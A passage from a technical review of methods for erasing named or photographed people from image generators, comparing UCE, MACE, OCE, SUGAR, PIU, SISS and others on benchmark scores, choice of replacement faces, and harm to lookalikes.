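MACE scored 89.78. The detector still recognised erased people in 4.31% of pictures, and recognised retained people in 84.56%, down from 93.88% before the edit. The erasure was nearly complete, but it made about a tenth of the previously recognisable portraits of retained people unrecognisable.

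Lu and colleagues showed how much the parts of the method depend on each other by removing some of them. The edit to the surrounding words, without adapters, left erased people recognisable in 68% of pictures. Adding adapters and averaging them cut this to 0.08%, but recognition of retained people fell to 32%. Merging the adapters by least squares instead raised that figure to 62%, and the focus on later noise levels accounted for the rest of the improvement.

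In the same experiments, UCE preserved other people well when erasing up to ten people, but deteriorated quickly beyond that. ESD erased its targets, but many of its pictures for their names no longer contained a face. The harmonic mean doesn't reflect this, because the detector doesn't recognise Bill Clinton in either a landscape or a stranger's portrait. Lu and colleagues therefore separately reported the proportion of pictures that contained faces.

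### Later scores on the same test

Sun and colleagues' Orthogonal Concept Erasure (OCE), from May 2026, starts from the criticism that UCE, by adding Δ to a matrix, changes the lengths of its columns and the angles between them as well as their directions. In a small experiment, they halved the cross-attention weights, and the model still drew a cat. Rotating a whole matrix slightly turned the cat into something else, while rotating each column separately ruined the picture. They concluded that a concept depends mostly on direction, and that general picture quality depends on the angles between columns.

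OCE therefore multiplies W by a rotation P instead of adding to it. (Strictly, P is any orthogonal matrix, so it can also reflect.) For one person, it minimises

‖PWC₁ − WC∗‖² + ‖PWC₀ − WC₀‖², subject to PᵀP = I

This is a classical problem with an exact solution. The program computes M = (WC∗)(WC₁)ᵀ + (WC₀)(WC₀)ᵀ, factors it by singular value decomposition into UΣVᵀ, and takes P = UVᵀ. One rotation can't move a hundred names exactly onto their replacements, so for large groups OCE relaxes the first term. It treats the targets' vectors as one subspace and the replacements' vectors as another, and penalizes rotated targets that point outside the replacements' subspace. On the 100-celebrity test, this change raised the score from 91.70 to 95.48.

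The table shows the results Sun and colleagues got when they ran several methods themselves. SPEED is another group's fast weight-editing method from 2025.

| Method | Erased people still recognised | Retained people recognised | Harmonic mean | Editing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99.17% | 97.51% | 1.65 | none |
| ESD | 18.84% | 24.16% | 37.24 | 30 minutes |
| UCE | 58.67% | 76.79% | 53.74 | 2.1 seconds |
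| MACE | 8.02% | 91.60% | 91.79 | 30 minutes |
| SPEED | 5.21% | 92.67% | 93.72 | 5.0 seconds, without preparation |
| OCE | 3.44% | 94.42% | 95.48 | 4.3 seconds |

OCE leads MACE by 5.7 points when one compares the scores in their original papers, but by only 3.7 points under the same test conditions. Sun and colleagues' rerun followed SPEED's version of the test, with five phrasings per name and 500 pictures for each group. MACE scored two points higher in this rerun than in Lu and colleagues' paper, and even the unedited model had different recognition rates.

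A more serious problem is that OCE receives the names of the 100 retained celebrities as input, so the test measures how well it protects people whose names it was given. Its performance depends partly on these names. When Sun and colleagues reduced the weight on them from 3 to 1, recognition of retained people fell from 94.42% to 89.57%. A company could also supply a list of celebrities, but it could never list everyone its model can draw.

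Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) used a harder test in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*. They erased Barack Obama, Rihanna, Margot Robbie and David Beckham, then checked the model on 50 other celebrities whose names had not been given to any of the methods. They consider earlier methods still unable to preserve close neighbours of the erased person, such as Will Smith when Obama is erased.

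The number of people to erase also matters a great deal. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, UCE scored 94.10 when erasing ten celebrities, not far behind OCE's 98.14, so a developer with only a few requests could probably use a 2023 method such as UCE. But the scores for 100 people may not carry over to thousands, and Lu and colleagues warned that MACE's decline between 10 and 100 people could continue as more are erased.

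### What should the name produce instead?

ESD doesn't specify what should replace the erased person. Wei and colleagues describe it as mapping the name to a blank prompt, though with η = 1 it goes further than that. *All but One* (2023) reports that the erased concept tends to turn into something completely unrelated, which is consistent with the missing faces in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

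Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Set You Straight*, explain this by the order in which a picture forms. The early steps guide the noise towards some natural-looking picture, and a model that is already avoiding the target at that stage may never reach one. Their method, ANT, leaves the early predictions alone and reverses the prompt's effect only later. In their demonstrations of the idea, the reversal turned a doctor into a model and a man into a woman, while the picture stayed realistic. So a method can produce a believable person without anyone choosing a replacement.

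Most other methods let the developer choose what replaces the person. Sun and colleagues redirected all 100 names to "celebrity". Selective Amnesia, a continual-learning approach to forgetting that Alvin Heng and Harold Soh published in 2023, can replace a famous actor with a description such as "a middle-aged man". Chatthee and colleagues note that "Barack Obama" could be redirected to "Person", "African American" or "U.S. president", and that the right choice is subjective.

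A user who asks for Obama giving a speech would get an anonymous speaker with the first of these options and an anonymous Black speaker with the second. With the third, they might get a different real president, who may object to being depicted.

The choice of replacement also affects other people. Chatthee and colleagues argue that a replacement far from the target in the model's representation requires larger changes to the weights, which cause more unintended damage. A close replacement needs a smaller edit, but it may preserve too much of the target. *All but One* found that redirecting a concept to a broad category also affects nearby concepts.

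Chatthee and colleagues avoid forcing the name all the way onto the replacement. Their training has a "push" term, which penalises the edited output for the name if it is still too similar to the original output. A "pull" term requires it to keep some of its original similarity to the generic replacement:

L_pull = max(m − sim(Wp_e, W₀p_g) / sim(W₀p_e, W₀p_g), 0)

Here p_e is the text vector of the erased name, p_g is that of the replacement, W₀ is the original matrix, W is the edited one, and sim is the cosine similarity. With the paper's setting of m = 0.4, the penalty is zero when the name keeps at least 40% of its original similarity to "person". The edit can then stop well before the name matches the replacement.

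GRACE, by Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026), computes a replacement from each prompt, so nobody has to choose one. It takes the prompt's embedding e_c and the target's embedding e_s, both scaled to length 1, and subtracts the part of the prompt that points in the target's direction:

e_safe ∝ e_c − (e_c · e_s) e_s

Training then rewards pictures that match what is left after the subtraction. If the prompt is "Barack Obama at a lectern", the picture should still show a lectern. The subtraction is imprecise for people, because the direction for "Barack Obama" presumably includes some of the text encoder's general information about men and politicians, which is also removed.

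To limit the damage, Gong and colleagues run many prompts about the target through the model and find the directions in which its internal features vary most. They then train small adapters, penalizing changes outside those directions, and add a gate that turns the adapters up only when the features respond strongly to the target. The original weights stay frozen, so if the model is published, anyone who has the files can remove the adapters and get the person back. Chatthee and colleagues exclude methods with separate modules from their comparison for this reason.

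The 100-celebrity test is a poor guide to which replacement is best. Sun and colleagues repeated it with several, and "celebrity" scored 95.48, "person" 95.32 and "car" 95.10, while a blank prompt scored 93.60. Replacing an actor with a car is worse for users than replacing them with a stranger, but a celebrity detector can't measure that difference.

### A name is not a person

The equations above represent the target by a name, alone or in a simple phrase. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is too narrow, because users can also write "the first Black U.S. president" or put the name in a long description of a scene. A model trained to erase only the bare name can still generate the target from these other wordings. The training can also damage the model's ability to generate other people, since a name on its own activates a lot that the target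 shares with them.

Their remedy, Diversified Unlearning, is an addition to existing methods. In place of "Henry Cavill" and "a man", the training pairs are prompts such as "a photo of Henry Cavill waving" and the same prompt with "a man" in his place. If c_e is the target, c_a the replacement and c a context, the erasing term becomes

‖ε_θ′(c + c_e) − ε_θ(c + c_a)‖²

averaged over many contexts. Because the context is the same on both sides, the only thing the model has to change is the person. A chatbot writes the prompts, and a recognition program keeps those that reliably produce the target in the original model.

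This doesn't work directly for UCE, which has no pictures to limit the edit and would erase "waving" along with the actor. Pham and colleagues instead mix the vectors for the name with 0.1% of the vectors for phrases like "a man". Larger amounts erased the target slightly more thoroughly but did much more damage to the model's depictions of other people.

Pham and colleagues erased ten celebrities at once, including Margot Robbie, Brad Pitt and Elon Musk, and tested the edited model on 2,000 pictures. The prompts ranged from just a name to scenes such as Henry Cavill jogging across a bridge at dawn beside another man. Another 1,500 prompts covered 15 celebrities who were not erased. A vision-language model rated how closely each picture resembled the person in the prompt, and they converted the ratings to a 0–100 scale. AP, AGE and ACE are erasure methods from 2024 and 2025.

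| Method | Resemblance to erased people, before → after diversifying | Resemblance to retained people, before → after diversifying |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.78 → 5.50 | 31.68 → 46.15 |
| UCE | 4.48 → 2.83 | 31.42 → 24.40 |
| AP | 13.55 → 6.10 | 14.97 → 51.15 |
| AGE | 18.84 → 12.59 | 6.98 → 12.59 |
| ACE | 29.45 → 13.53 | 76.72 → 75.05 |

Varied prompts made the erasure more thorough for all five methods, and cut the remaining resemblance by more than half for ESD, AP and ACE. For AP the improvement in other people's pictures was enormous. But Pham and colleagues' claim that their approach consistently improves preservation as well doesn't hold on this measure, because UCE lost seven points and ACE nearly two. (Both did better on some of the other measures, which compare pictures in general and not identity.)

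In a separate trial that used ESD to erase Henry Cavill, erasure improved as the training prompts became more detailed, up to scenes in which he interacts with another person. Even more detailed prompts made erasure worse. Pham and colleagues think this is because prompts with many other details, such as bridges, dawns and campaign T-shirts, contain too little signal about Cavill. The number of prompts mattered much less, and five worked about as well as fifty.

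The diversified version of AP also makes the erased person harder to recover. Pham and colleagues attacked the edited models by adding noise during generation, which can bring back a person whom the edit suppressed but did not remove. Under this attack, the resemblance score was 39.63 for ordinary AP and 14.94 for the diversified version.

The celebrity experiment doesn't test the example that motivates it, because all its training and test prompts contain the celebrity's name. The test prompts vary only the setting, pose and companions. Pham and colleagues did try prompts without a name on one target, the video-game character Mario, whom they described as a short Italian plumber with a red hat and a moustache. Diversifying AP's training modestly reduced the resemblance score, from 38.13 to 33.75, but the images still resembled Mario.

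## How is a person erased from a model that works from photos of faces?

An image generator has usually been trained on too few captioned photos of a private person to connect her name with her face. If someone types a schoolteacher's name into Stable Diffusion, the model draws a stranger. A photo-based generator, though, can draw her from a single photo. *MagicNaming* (Zhao, 2025) trains an encoder that turns any face photo into an embedding that works in a prompt the way a celebrity's name does. The encoder works with SDXL, a larger successor to early Stable Diffusion, and with the many models derived from it.

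Photos of the same woman from different days map to slightly different points in the generator's space of faces, so an erasure method has to redirect a whole region. The main choice is whose face the generator should produce instead when someone submits her photo.

### A face on the far side of the average

Seo and colleagues called their 2024 method GUIDE, short for Generative Unlearning for Any Identity. It is now dated, but later work on face GANs still uses it as the baseline. It treats the target person's latent code as the average code plus an offset:

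w_u = w̄ + w_id

The offset w_id contains whatever distinguishes this person from the average face. The obvious replacement would be the average face itself. GUIDE goes past it, as the formulas in *LEGATO* show, and takes a step of fixed length d out the other side:

w_t = w̄ − d · w_id / ‖w_id‖

Roughly speaking, someone with a broad face and heavy brows gets a replacement whose face is slightly narrower and brows slightly lighter than average.

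Training then changes the generator so that the old code produces the new face. The loss compares the generator's internal features, the general look of the pictures, and the face embeddings. A single photo gives only one code, so GUIDE also takes short steps Δ from it towards random other faces. It trains each code w_u + Δ to produce what the original generator produced from w_t + Δ, so that codes near the person's code change too. Another term keeps the output for randomly drawn codes the same.

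Erasing one person this way works fairly well. *LEGATO* includes a test on celebrity photos from outside the GAN's training set, scored by comparing the pictures before and after the edit. GUIDE reduced identity similarity to 0.02 for the photo it erased from and to 0.23 for other photos of the same person. Erasing from one photo removes most of the person's likeness, although other photos may still bring some of it back.

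GUIDE updates the same weights for every request. Huang, Chen and colleagues report in *ROVER* that a new request can weaken or even reverse an earlier one, so that erased people re-emerge. The figures in *LEGATO* are consistent with this. With three people erased, GUIDE's score on their other photos was 0.47, about twice the score with one person erased.

*LEGATO* keeps GUIDE's replacement but freezes the generator and inserts small trainable networks between its stages. Each of these changes the features h in four steps:

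h(t+1) = h(t) + Δt · f(h(t), t, θ)

The features change in steps computed with Euler's method, the simplest numerical way to solve a differential equation. An extra penalty keeps successive steps similar, so that the features change smoothly. Training adjusts 1.5 million parameters instead of 28 million. With three people erased, the score on other photos of them was 0.20, compared with 0.47 for GUIDE. With one person erased, the FID between the old and new generators' pictures was 6.09, compared with 7.44 for GUIDE.

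Some of *LEGATO*'s claims are less well supported than these numbers. It presents the step size Δt as a way to control how strongly the model forgets, but raising Δt from 0.1 to 1.0 only moved the score on other photos from 0.18 to 0.15. It also argues that erasing several people need not cause conflicts, with a proof that relies on the solution paths of such equations never crossing. That keeps two people distinct from each other, but a retained person's face can still change a lot without crossing anyone's path. The experiments erase at most three people and measure retention by FID, not by identity.

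### A separate substitute for each person

In *SUGAR*, Nguyen and colleagues replace GUIDE's fixed rule with a small network T that reads the target's offset and proposes a direction for the replacement:

w_t = w̄ − d · T(w_id) / ‖T(w_id)‖

They train T before they touch the generator, with this loss:

L_de = λ_mse L_mse − λ_per L_per − λ_id L_id

The first term keeps the generator's internal features for the replacement close to those for the target. Subtracting the other terms pushes the replacement to look different from the target and to have a different face embedding. The result is a different person with the same broad appearance, often with the target's glasses, hair and skin colour. When Nguyen and colleagues dropped the identity term, the replacements still visibly resembled the targets. When they dropped the feature term, the replacements stopped looking like faces. A single network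 T handles every target, so a developer doesn't need to train one for each request.

The second stage edits the generator. Like GUIDE, it redirects both the target's code and codes near it:

L_forget = L_map(w_u, Θ(w_u)) + λ_nei L_map(w_u,a, Θ(w_u,a))

Here L_map is GUIDE's three-part loss, Θ gives the learned replacement, and w_u,a is a nearby code. SUGAR also tries to protect people slightly further out. It places sample points on a sphere around the target's code and estimates how much each weight of the generator matters to the faces at those points:

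F_i = average of (∂ℓ / ∂θ_i)²

L_ewc = ½ Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

The loss ℓ measures how far the output at the sample points has moved from the original generator's output, and θ* are the original weights. Changing a weight with a large F_i incurs a large penalty. The technique is called elastic weight consolidation, and researchers first used it to stop networks forgetting old tasks while learning new ones. In the published settings, codes within 15 units of the target count as the target person, and the protected points lie 30 units away.

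(There is a puzzle in the formula. At the original weights the output has not moved at all, so ℓ is at its minimum, its slope is zero and every F_i should be zero too. The actual code presumably calculates something slightly different.)

The choice of replacement face affects retained people much more than the protection of weights does. Leaving out L_ewc, the loss term that protects weights, lowered the identity similarity of retained people from 0.590 to 0.581, while going back to GUIDE's replacement face lowered it to 0.324.

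The table shows the main comparison on FFHQ, the collection of face photos the GAN was trained on. Each score compares the pictures the generator makes from the same code before and after the edit, so a retained person the edit didn't affect would score 1.

| People erased | Retained people, GUIDE | Retained people, SUGAR | Erased people, GUIDE | Erased people, SUGAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
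| 5 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.45 | −0.03 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.24 |

After GUIDE erases 50 people, the generator can no longer reproduce anyone from this collection, including the people it was supposed to keep. This mostly explains GUIDE's low scores for the erased people, which make it look more thorough than SUGAR. SUGAR preserves the retained people much better, and volunteers who compared the faces recognised those people far more often in SUGAR's images than in GUIDE's.

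SUGAR still changes the people it should retain. Erasing one person lowered the score for retained people to 0.57, a large drop for one request. With 50 people erased, the scores for retained and erased people were only 0.12 apart. The damage was smaller in the other two test sets. With one person erased, retained people scored 0.71 on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and 0.65 on randomly sampled faces. On the random faces, GUIDE was close behind at 0.61 and had a better FID.

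Nguyen and colleagues advertise an improvement of up to 700% in how well the model retains other people. That figure appears to be the average of the five percentage improvements on FFHQ. Most of it comes from the last row of the table, where dividing by GUIDE's score of 0.01 gives an improvement of about 3,000%. In the first row the improvement is 74%.

In a larger trial, retained people scored 0.47 after SUGAR erased 100 people and 0.41 after it erased 200, compared with 0.14 and 0.10 for GUIDE. Nguyen and colleagues noticed slight changes in some retained faces at this scale. SUGAR also preserved retained people better when requests arrived two at a time over four rounds, with a final score of 0.62 compared with 0.22 for GUIDE. Adding glasses or a tattoo to a target's photo did not undo the erasure. A full run of SUGAR took about four hours on one graphics card, compared with six for GUIDE.

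The developer can adjust d to control how different the replacement is. Smaller values remove more of the target's features but do more damage to the model's images of other people. Someone who has asked to be erased may well disagree with the developer about the right setting.

### A shared replacement reveals who was erased

GUIDE's replacement faces look almost identical, although they should differ because each lies in its own direction from the average face. All of them are a fixed distance from that average, and if the distance is short, they will all look fairly average.

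This creates a privacy problem. Suppose a stalker uploads a woman's photo and the service returns the same bland face it returns for several other people. The stalker now knows that she asked to be erased, and might guess why. Nguyen and colleagues call this a recognisable signature. An attacker could learn the standard face and test any photo against it. When the researchers plotted the generator's internal features in two dimensions, the people erased by GUIDE formed a separate cluster, while those erased by SUGAR were mixed in with retained people.

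Methods that replace people with noise are even easier to detect. Nguyen and colleagues ran Selective Amnesia on the same task, and its output for erased people was so unlike a face that the recogniser couldn't compute a score.

The argument for varied replacements is convincing, but the only evidence for SUGAR's privacy is that plot and some measures of how much the pictures vary. An attack that tried to pick out erased people would be a better test. Varied replacements also offer little protection against someone who kept a copy of the original generator. That person can run the same photo through both versions and see whether the face changes into someone else. This check is less reliable because SUGAR also changes retained people, but that side effect is itself a flaw.

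### Sending the person to somebody else's identity

*PIU*, from May 2026, applies the idea of replacement to Arc2Face, the diffusion model that draws a person from a face embedding. Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues started from ESD, which relies on the prediction for a blank prompt. Arc2Face always expects an identity, and a blank gave unstable and less realistic faces. PIU therefore uses the prediction for another identity:

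ε̂_forget = ε_θ*(z_t, t, c_a) − η [ε_θ*(z_t, t, c_f) − ε_θ*(z_t, t, c_a)]

L_forget = average of ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c_f) − ε̂_forget‖²

Here c_f is the condition computed from the target person's face embedding, c_a is the one for the replacement, θ* is the frozen original model and θ is the copy in training. With η = 0, the target's embedding should simply produce the replacement. With η = 1, the model aims for twice the replacement's prediction minus the target's, so it overshoots in the direction away from the target. The second loss keeps the predictions for retained people unchanged:

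L_preserve = average of ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c_r) − ε_θ*(z_t, t, c_r)‖²

PIU trains on random noise in place of the target's photos, because the thing to change is the response to an embedding. It also mixes the embeddings of the target's photos in random proportions, so that the edit covers the region between them. To decide which weights to train, Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues measured how strongly each cross-attention layer distinguishes between people and chose the most sensitive blocks, about 4% of the model. (IREU takes another route and edits the encoder that reads the photo.)

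A trial with ten target people shows why the method includes each part. Before the edit, identity similarity was 0.76 for the targets and 0.73 for retained people.

| Version of PIU | Target person | Retained people |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement only (η = 0) | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| With the preservation loss | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| With the push away from the target | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Training only the chosen layers | 0.28 | 0.71 |

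Protecting other people almost cancelled the erasure, and pushing the model away from the target restored it. Pushing harder, with η = 3, lowered the target's score to 0.19 but made the pictures noticeably worse. Training the entire model made results much worse for everyone else, whose score fell to 0.29.

The main test erased 50 people one at a time. Target people scored 0.31 afterwards and retained people scored 0.72. A second face recogniser, which plays no part in Arc2Face, gave almost the same results. UCE, the fast weight-editing method for names, did poorly in the same test, leaving target people at 0.59. In a smaller trial of UCE, the recogniser still matched every picture to the target under every setting.

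This is the best result so far for a photo-based diffusion model, but the conditions were favourable. Each target had about 15 photos on average, and PIU used roughly two-thirds of them for erasing, whereas GUIDE needs only one. PIU also erased only one person from each model. The targets were celebrities from CelebA-HQ, which was part of Arc2Face's training data, so it is still unknown how well PIU erases a private person whose photos were not in that data.

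*PIU*'s closest predecessor is WID, the method in *Unlearn and Protect* (2025). WID also trains the target's embedding to produce another person, but uses a penalty based on face embeddings instead of the push and the preservation loss. In the *Unlearn and Protect* experiments, a recogniser identified the erased person in only 1.5% of pictures. WID's custom model was never released, so Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues rebuilt the method on Arc2Face. Their version erased the target about as well as PIU, with a score of 0.32, but the score for retained people fell to 0.44 and they began to look like the replacement. The comparison isn't quite fair to WID, because they trained it for 100 steps and *Unlearn and Protect* recommends at least 1,000, although longer runs made their version worse.

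### How far away should the replacement be?

PIU chooses its replacement by identity similarity. It averages the face embeddings of each person's photos, compares these averages with the target's, and picks at random from the people whose similarity to the target is within 0.01 of a chosen value τ. A replacement that is too similar gives the training almost nothing to change. One that is too different could require the model to pass through parts of the space where there are no realistic faces. Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues settled on τ = 0.2, which is an angle of about 78 degrees between the two embeddings. They tested five values on 20 target people:

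| Similarity of replacement to target (τ) | Target person after erasure | Retained people | Shift in retained people's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.712 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.713 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.716 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.714 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.713 | 0.48 |

The last column measures how much the batch of pictures as a whole has changed, and lower is better.

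They describe a clear trade-off in which more distant replacements erase better but harm other people more. The better erasure is visible in the table, but the harm is hard to see, since the scores for retained people differ by at most 0.004. The case for 0.2 over 0.1 depends largely on the last column, which goes up and down with no obvious pattern and may be mostly noise. They also say that a combined score for erasing and keeping people gets worse with distance, but in their results it is best at 0.1.

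So a developer who cares most about erasure has some reason to choose 0.1. The warning about extreme distances is sensible in theory, but it concerns embeddings that point in nearly opposite directions, and the experiment did not test any close to that. Values of 0.4 and above are risky because PIU identifies people by automatically grouping similar photos, so the "replacement" can turn out to be the target again.

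### The replacement is a real person

The replacement identity in *PIU* is the average face embedding of a real celebrity from the CelebA-HQ dataset. A caption in the paper calls it a synthetic identity, but only the example pictures are synthetic, since Arc2Face generated them.

This method protects the erased person partly by exposing the celebrity. If a user uploads an erased woman's photo to make an intimate fake, the edited model shifts the result towards the celebrity, who didn't agree to take her place and probably doesn't know about it. If the celebrity later asks to be erased as well, the developer has to find a new replacement for both of them. In Europe the developer would probably also need a legal basis for using the celebrity's embedding in this way.

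It is less clear how recognisable the celebrity would be. The push away from the target makes the result overshoot the replacement, so it need not be an exact likeness. Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues say that the pictures shift towards the replacement's facial features, and their examples include changes of sex and ethnicity. But their main scores measure how far the pictures have moved from the target, not how close they have come to the celebrity. The researchers did check that retained people don't take on the celebrity's face, and the similarity was only 0.02 with the preservation loss at its usual weight.

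PIU's equations don't require the replacement to be a real person. A developer could invent a face embedding at the same distance from the target and reject it if it came too close to anyone in a large collection of photos. The result could still resemble a living person, as could SUGAR's learned faces, but this would be much better than deliberately choosing a real person.

Shaheryar, Lee and Jung, who also developed WID, tried a different approach the same year in *Black Hole-Driven Identity Absorbing in Diffusion Models* (2025). Their method, BIA, works in h-space, the activations at the narrowest point of the denoising network, where small changes can alter the meaning of a picture. It draws in nearby points that belong to other identities and wraps them around the target, so that the target's identity disappears among them. A separate "semantic" loss preserves characteristics that don't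 identify the person. Using several neighbours might make it less likely that one of them appears as the replacement, but an imprecise edit would also affect those neighbours first. BIA is for ordinary diffusion models, and Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues left it out of their comparison, noting that its code isn't public.

### People whom no input can single out

Some diffusion models take neither a name nor a photo as input. They start from noise and produce a random face, so there is no embedding to redirect. A developer can only train the model not to produce the target's photo.

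Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025), in *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, proposed a method called SISS for removing particular training photos. Suppose a model learned from n photos and k of them have to go. The ordinary training loss on the remaining photos equals the loss on all the photos minus the removed photos' share:

L = n/(n−k) · L_all − k/(n−k) · L_removed

Minimising this is the same as continuing to train on the remaining photos, with the aim of reaching the model that retraining without the removed photos would have produced. But it has almost no effect in the short run. SISS therefore multiplies the second term by 1 + s, with s above zero, so that training makes the model worse at denoising the removed photos. Alberti and colleagues adjust s so that the push to forget is about a tenth as strong as the push to remember.

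Importance sampling saves computation because the network processes one noisy picture instead of two. The program draws a noisy picture that could have come from either a retained or a removed photo, and weights the two terms by how likely each origin is.

SISS was tested on a model trained on CelebA-HQ's 30,000 portraits by removing six celebrity photos, one per run. In each run, a moderate amount of noise was added to the photo, the model cleaned it up, and a copy detector compared the result with the original. The similarity score was 0.87 before the edit and 0.36 after 60 training steps. Continuing to train on the other photos left it at 0.87. Pure gradient ascent, which only trains the model to do worse on the removed photo, lowered the score to 0.02 but ruined the model's other pictures.

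The theoretical guarantee for SISS covers only the version with s = 0. With the extra weight that makes the method work, the loss no longer matches retraining. *ReTrack* (2025), which presents a competing method, argues that SISS depends on this biased term and that importance sampling mainly saves computation. The results of Alberti and colleagues support that reading, because SISS without importance sampling reached a lower copy score of 0.32 with better picture quality.

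SISS transferred badly to photo-based generation. When Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues adapted it to Arc2Face, identity similarity fell to 0.59 for the target and 0.58 for the people meant to be retained, so it damaged both about equally.

In March 2026 Lee and colleagues brought replacement to models without prompts. Their replacement is the target photo edited to show a different identity, which takes an automatic editor less than five seconds. During training, the model gets the noisy target photo x_t, but the method calculates the "correct" noise as if the clean picture had been the edited one, x_s:

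ε′ = (x_t − √ᾱₜ · x_s) / √(1 − ᾱₜ)

The forgetting loss trains the model to move towards the edited face when it removes noise from the target photo. A second loss trains it normally on other photos. The forgetting loss never gets more than 5% of the total weight, and it gets the most at high noise levels, where the general shape of a picture forms. If the two losses pull the model's weights in opposite directions, the method removes the part of the forgetting update that conflicts with the second loss. This last step made almost no difference in tests.

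With one photo removed, the FID between the old and new models' pictures was 9.8, compared with 15.7 for SISS, so the edit changed other output less. When photos of four celebrities were removed in turn, the figures were 17.5 and 26.8. Careful photo editing may not be essential, however. When Lee and colleagues replaced the four celebrities with random other people from the dataset, the FID was 13.9, better than with the edited photos. But for one celebrity, the edited photo was clearly better.

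The lightest edit tested failed to bring the copy score below 0.4, the paper's threshold for successful forgetting. The heaviest reduced it to 0.19 but made other pictures somewhat worse. The method worked about as well on a photo that was not in the training data, which matters for private people.

The copy detector is the weak point of these experiments because it checks only whether the model reproduces a particular photo. If the model generated a new portrait of the same woman in a different pose, she could still be counted as forgotten. In one trial, Lee and colleagues used a mirror image of the target photo as the replacement. They counted the target as forgotten, with a copy score of 0.40, although a mirrored portrait still shows the same person.

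## What happens to lookalikes, namesakes and other people in the picture?

Erasure methods change weights that the model also uses to draw other people. A short calculation shows why the people most similar to the target are the hardest to leave unaffected, and the tradeoffs of protecting them.

### A worked example

Take a one-step weight edit of the kind UCE makes, with one target and one lookalike. Let c₁ be the target's text vector and c₂ the lookalike's, both scaled to length 1, and let s be the cosine similarity between them. The edit Δ should shift the model's output for the target by v, which is the distance from the target to the replacement. A penalty λ discourages large changes to the weights, so the edit minimises

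‖Δc₁ − v‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

The edit that minimizes the objective depends only on an input's component along c₁ and changes the output only along v, because any other change adds to the penalty without moving the target closer to the replacement. So Δ = k · v c₁ᵀ for some number k. Substituting this gives (1 − k)² + λk², multiplied by the squared length of v, which is smallest when k = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.1, the target moves 1/1.1 ≈ 91% of the intended distance.

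The same edit moves the lookalike by k · s. If s is 0.8, she moves 0.8/1.1 = 73% of the distance, even though nobody asked to erase her.

Now suppose the developer requires the lookalike to stay exactly where she is, so that Δc₂ = 0. The edit can then use only the part of the target's vector that the lookalike doesn't share, c₁ − s · c₂, which has a squared length of 1 − s². Repeating the minimisation with this shorter vector gives

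target's movement = (1 − s²) / (1 − s² + λ)

For s = 0.8, this is 0.36/0.46 = 78%. For s = 0.95, it is 0.0975/0.1975 = 49%, so fully protecting a very close lookalike leaves the target only about half erased.

One compromise is to add a preservation term, ‖Δc₂‖², with the same weight as the erasing term. The table shows how far each person moves in all three cases.

| Protection for the lookalike | Target, s = 0.8 | Lookalike, s = 0.8 | Target, s = 0.95 | Lookalike, s = 0.95 |
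|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 73% | 91% | 86% |
| Same weight as erasing | 81% | 14% | 64% | 31% |
| Full | 78% | 0% | 49% | 0% |

At a similarity of 0.8, equal weighting cuts the lookalike's movement by four-fifths and weakens the target's erasure by only ten points. At 0.95, it weakens the erasure by 27 points, and the lookalike still moves by almost a third.

Without the penalty, the target could move the full distance however close the lookalike was, as long as their vectors differed at all. But the edit would have to be 1.7 times as large at a similarity of 0.8 as it would be with nobody to protect, and 3.2 times as large at 0.95. A larger edit has more effect on anyone else whose vector points partly the same way, so protecting the people on a list can shift the damage onto people who aren't on it. *Closed Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) describes a method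 that restricts the edit to changes that barely affect the preserved concepts, which is close to the "full protection" row.

The example leaves out most of what happens in a real generator. A prompt has dozens of vectors, and they pass through many layers at every step. Moving someone's vector by 73% doesn't make her face 73% different, since it might look much the same up to some point and then suddenly become someone else's. Most importantly, s measures the similarity of two text vectors rather than two faces. The text encoder may place the names of two actors with the same jaw far apart, and the names of two politicians who look nothing alike close together.

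### Random celebrities and similar ones

EMMA, the benchmark by Wei and colleagues, provides the best evidence on people whose names a user might type. It appeared at CVPR 2026, a major computer-vision conference, and covers 206 erasure targets, including objects, art styles, logos and 50 celebrities chosen to balance gender and ethnicity.

For each erased celebrity, the edited model generated 30 pictures per prompt from "a photo of" prompts naming 15 randomly chosen celebrities and the five most similar to the erased one. The GIPHY detector checked whether each picture showed the right person. The table also includes two methods from 2023, Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not. Forget-Me-Not has its own baseline because it ran on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

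| Model | Target no longer recognised | Random celebrities recognised | Similar celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 10.3% | 78.7% | 82.2% |
| Concept Ablation | 71.0% | 89.6% | 87.2% |
| ESD | 96.8% | 78.1% | 68.6% |
| UCE | 99.7% | 86.6% | 81.4% |
| MACE | 97.3% | 89.9% | 89.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, unedited | 9.5% | 81.7% | 84.4% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 22.0% | 69.8% | 67.5% |

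All five methods treat similar people worse than random people when each group is compared with its own score in the unedited model. The gap is 4 points for MACE, 5 for Forget-Me-Not, 6 for Concept Ablation, 9 for UCE and 13 for ESD. Under ESD, similar people lose almost 14 points, while random people lose less than one. MACE looks almost harmless when the two groups' scores after erasure are compared directly, but that comparison understates the harm because the unedited model draws the similar celebrities slightly better than the random ones.

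MACE still does less damage to other people than to other objects. After it erased an everyday object, recognition was 91.6% for random objects and 79.4% for similar ones. The unedited model drew both groups equally well.

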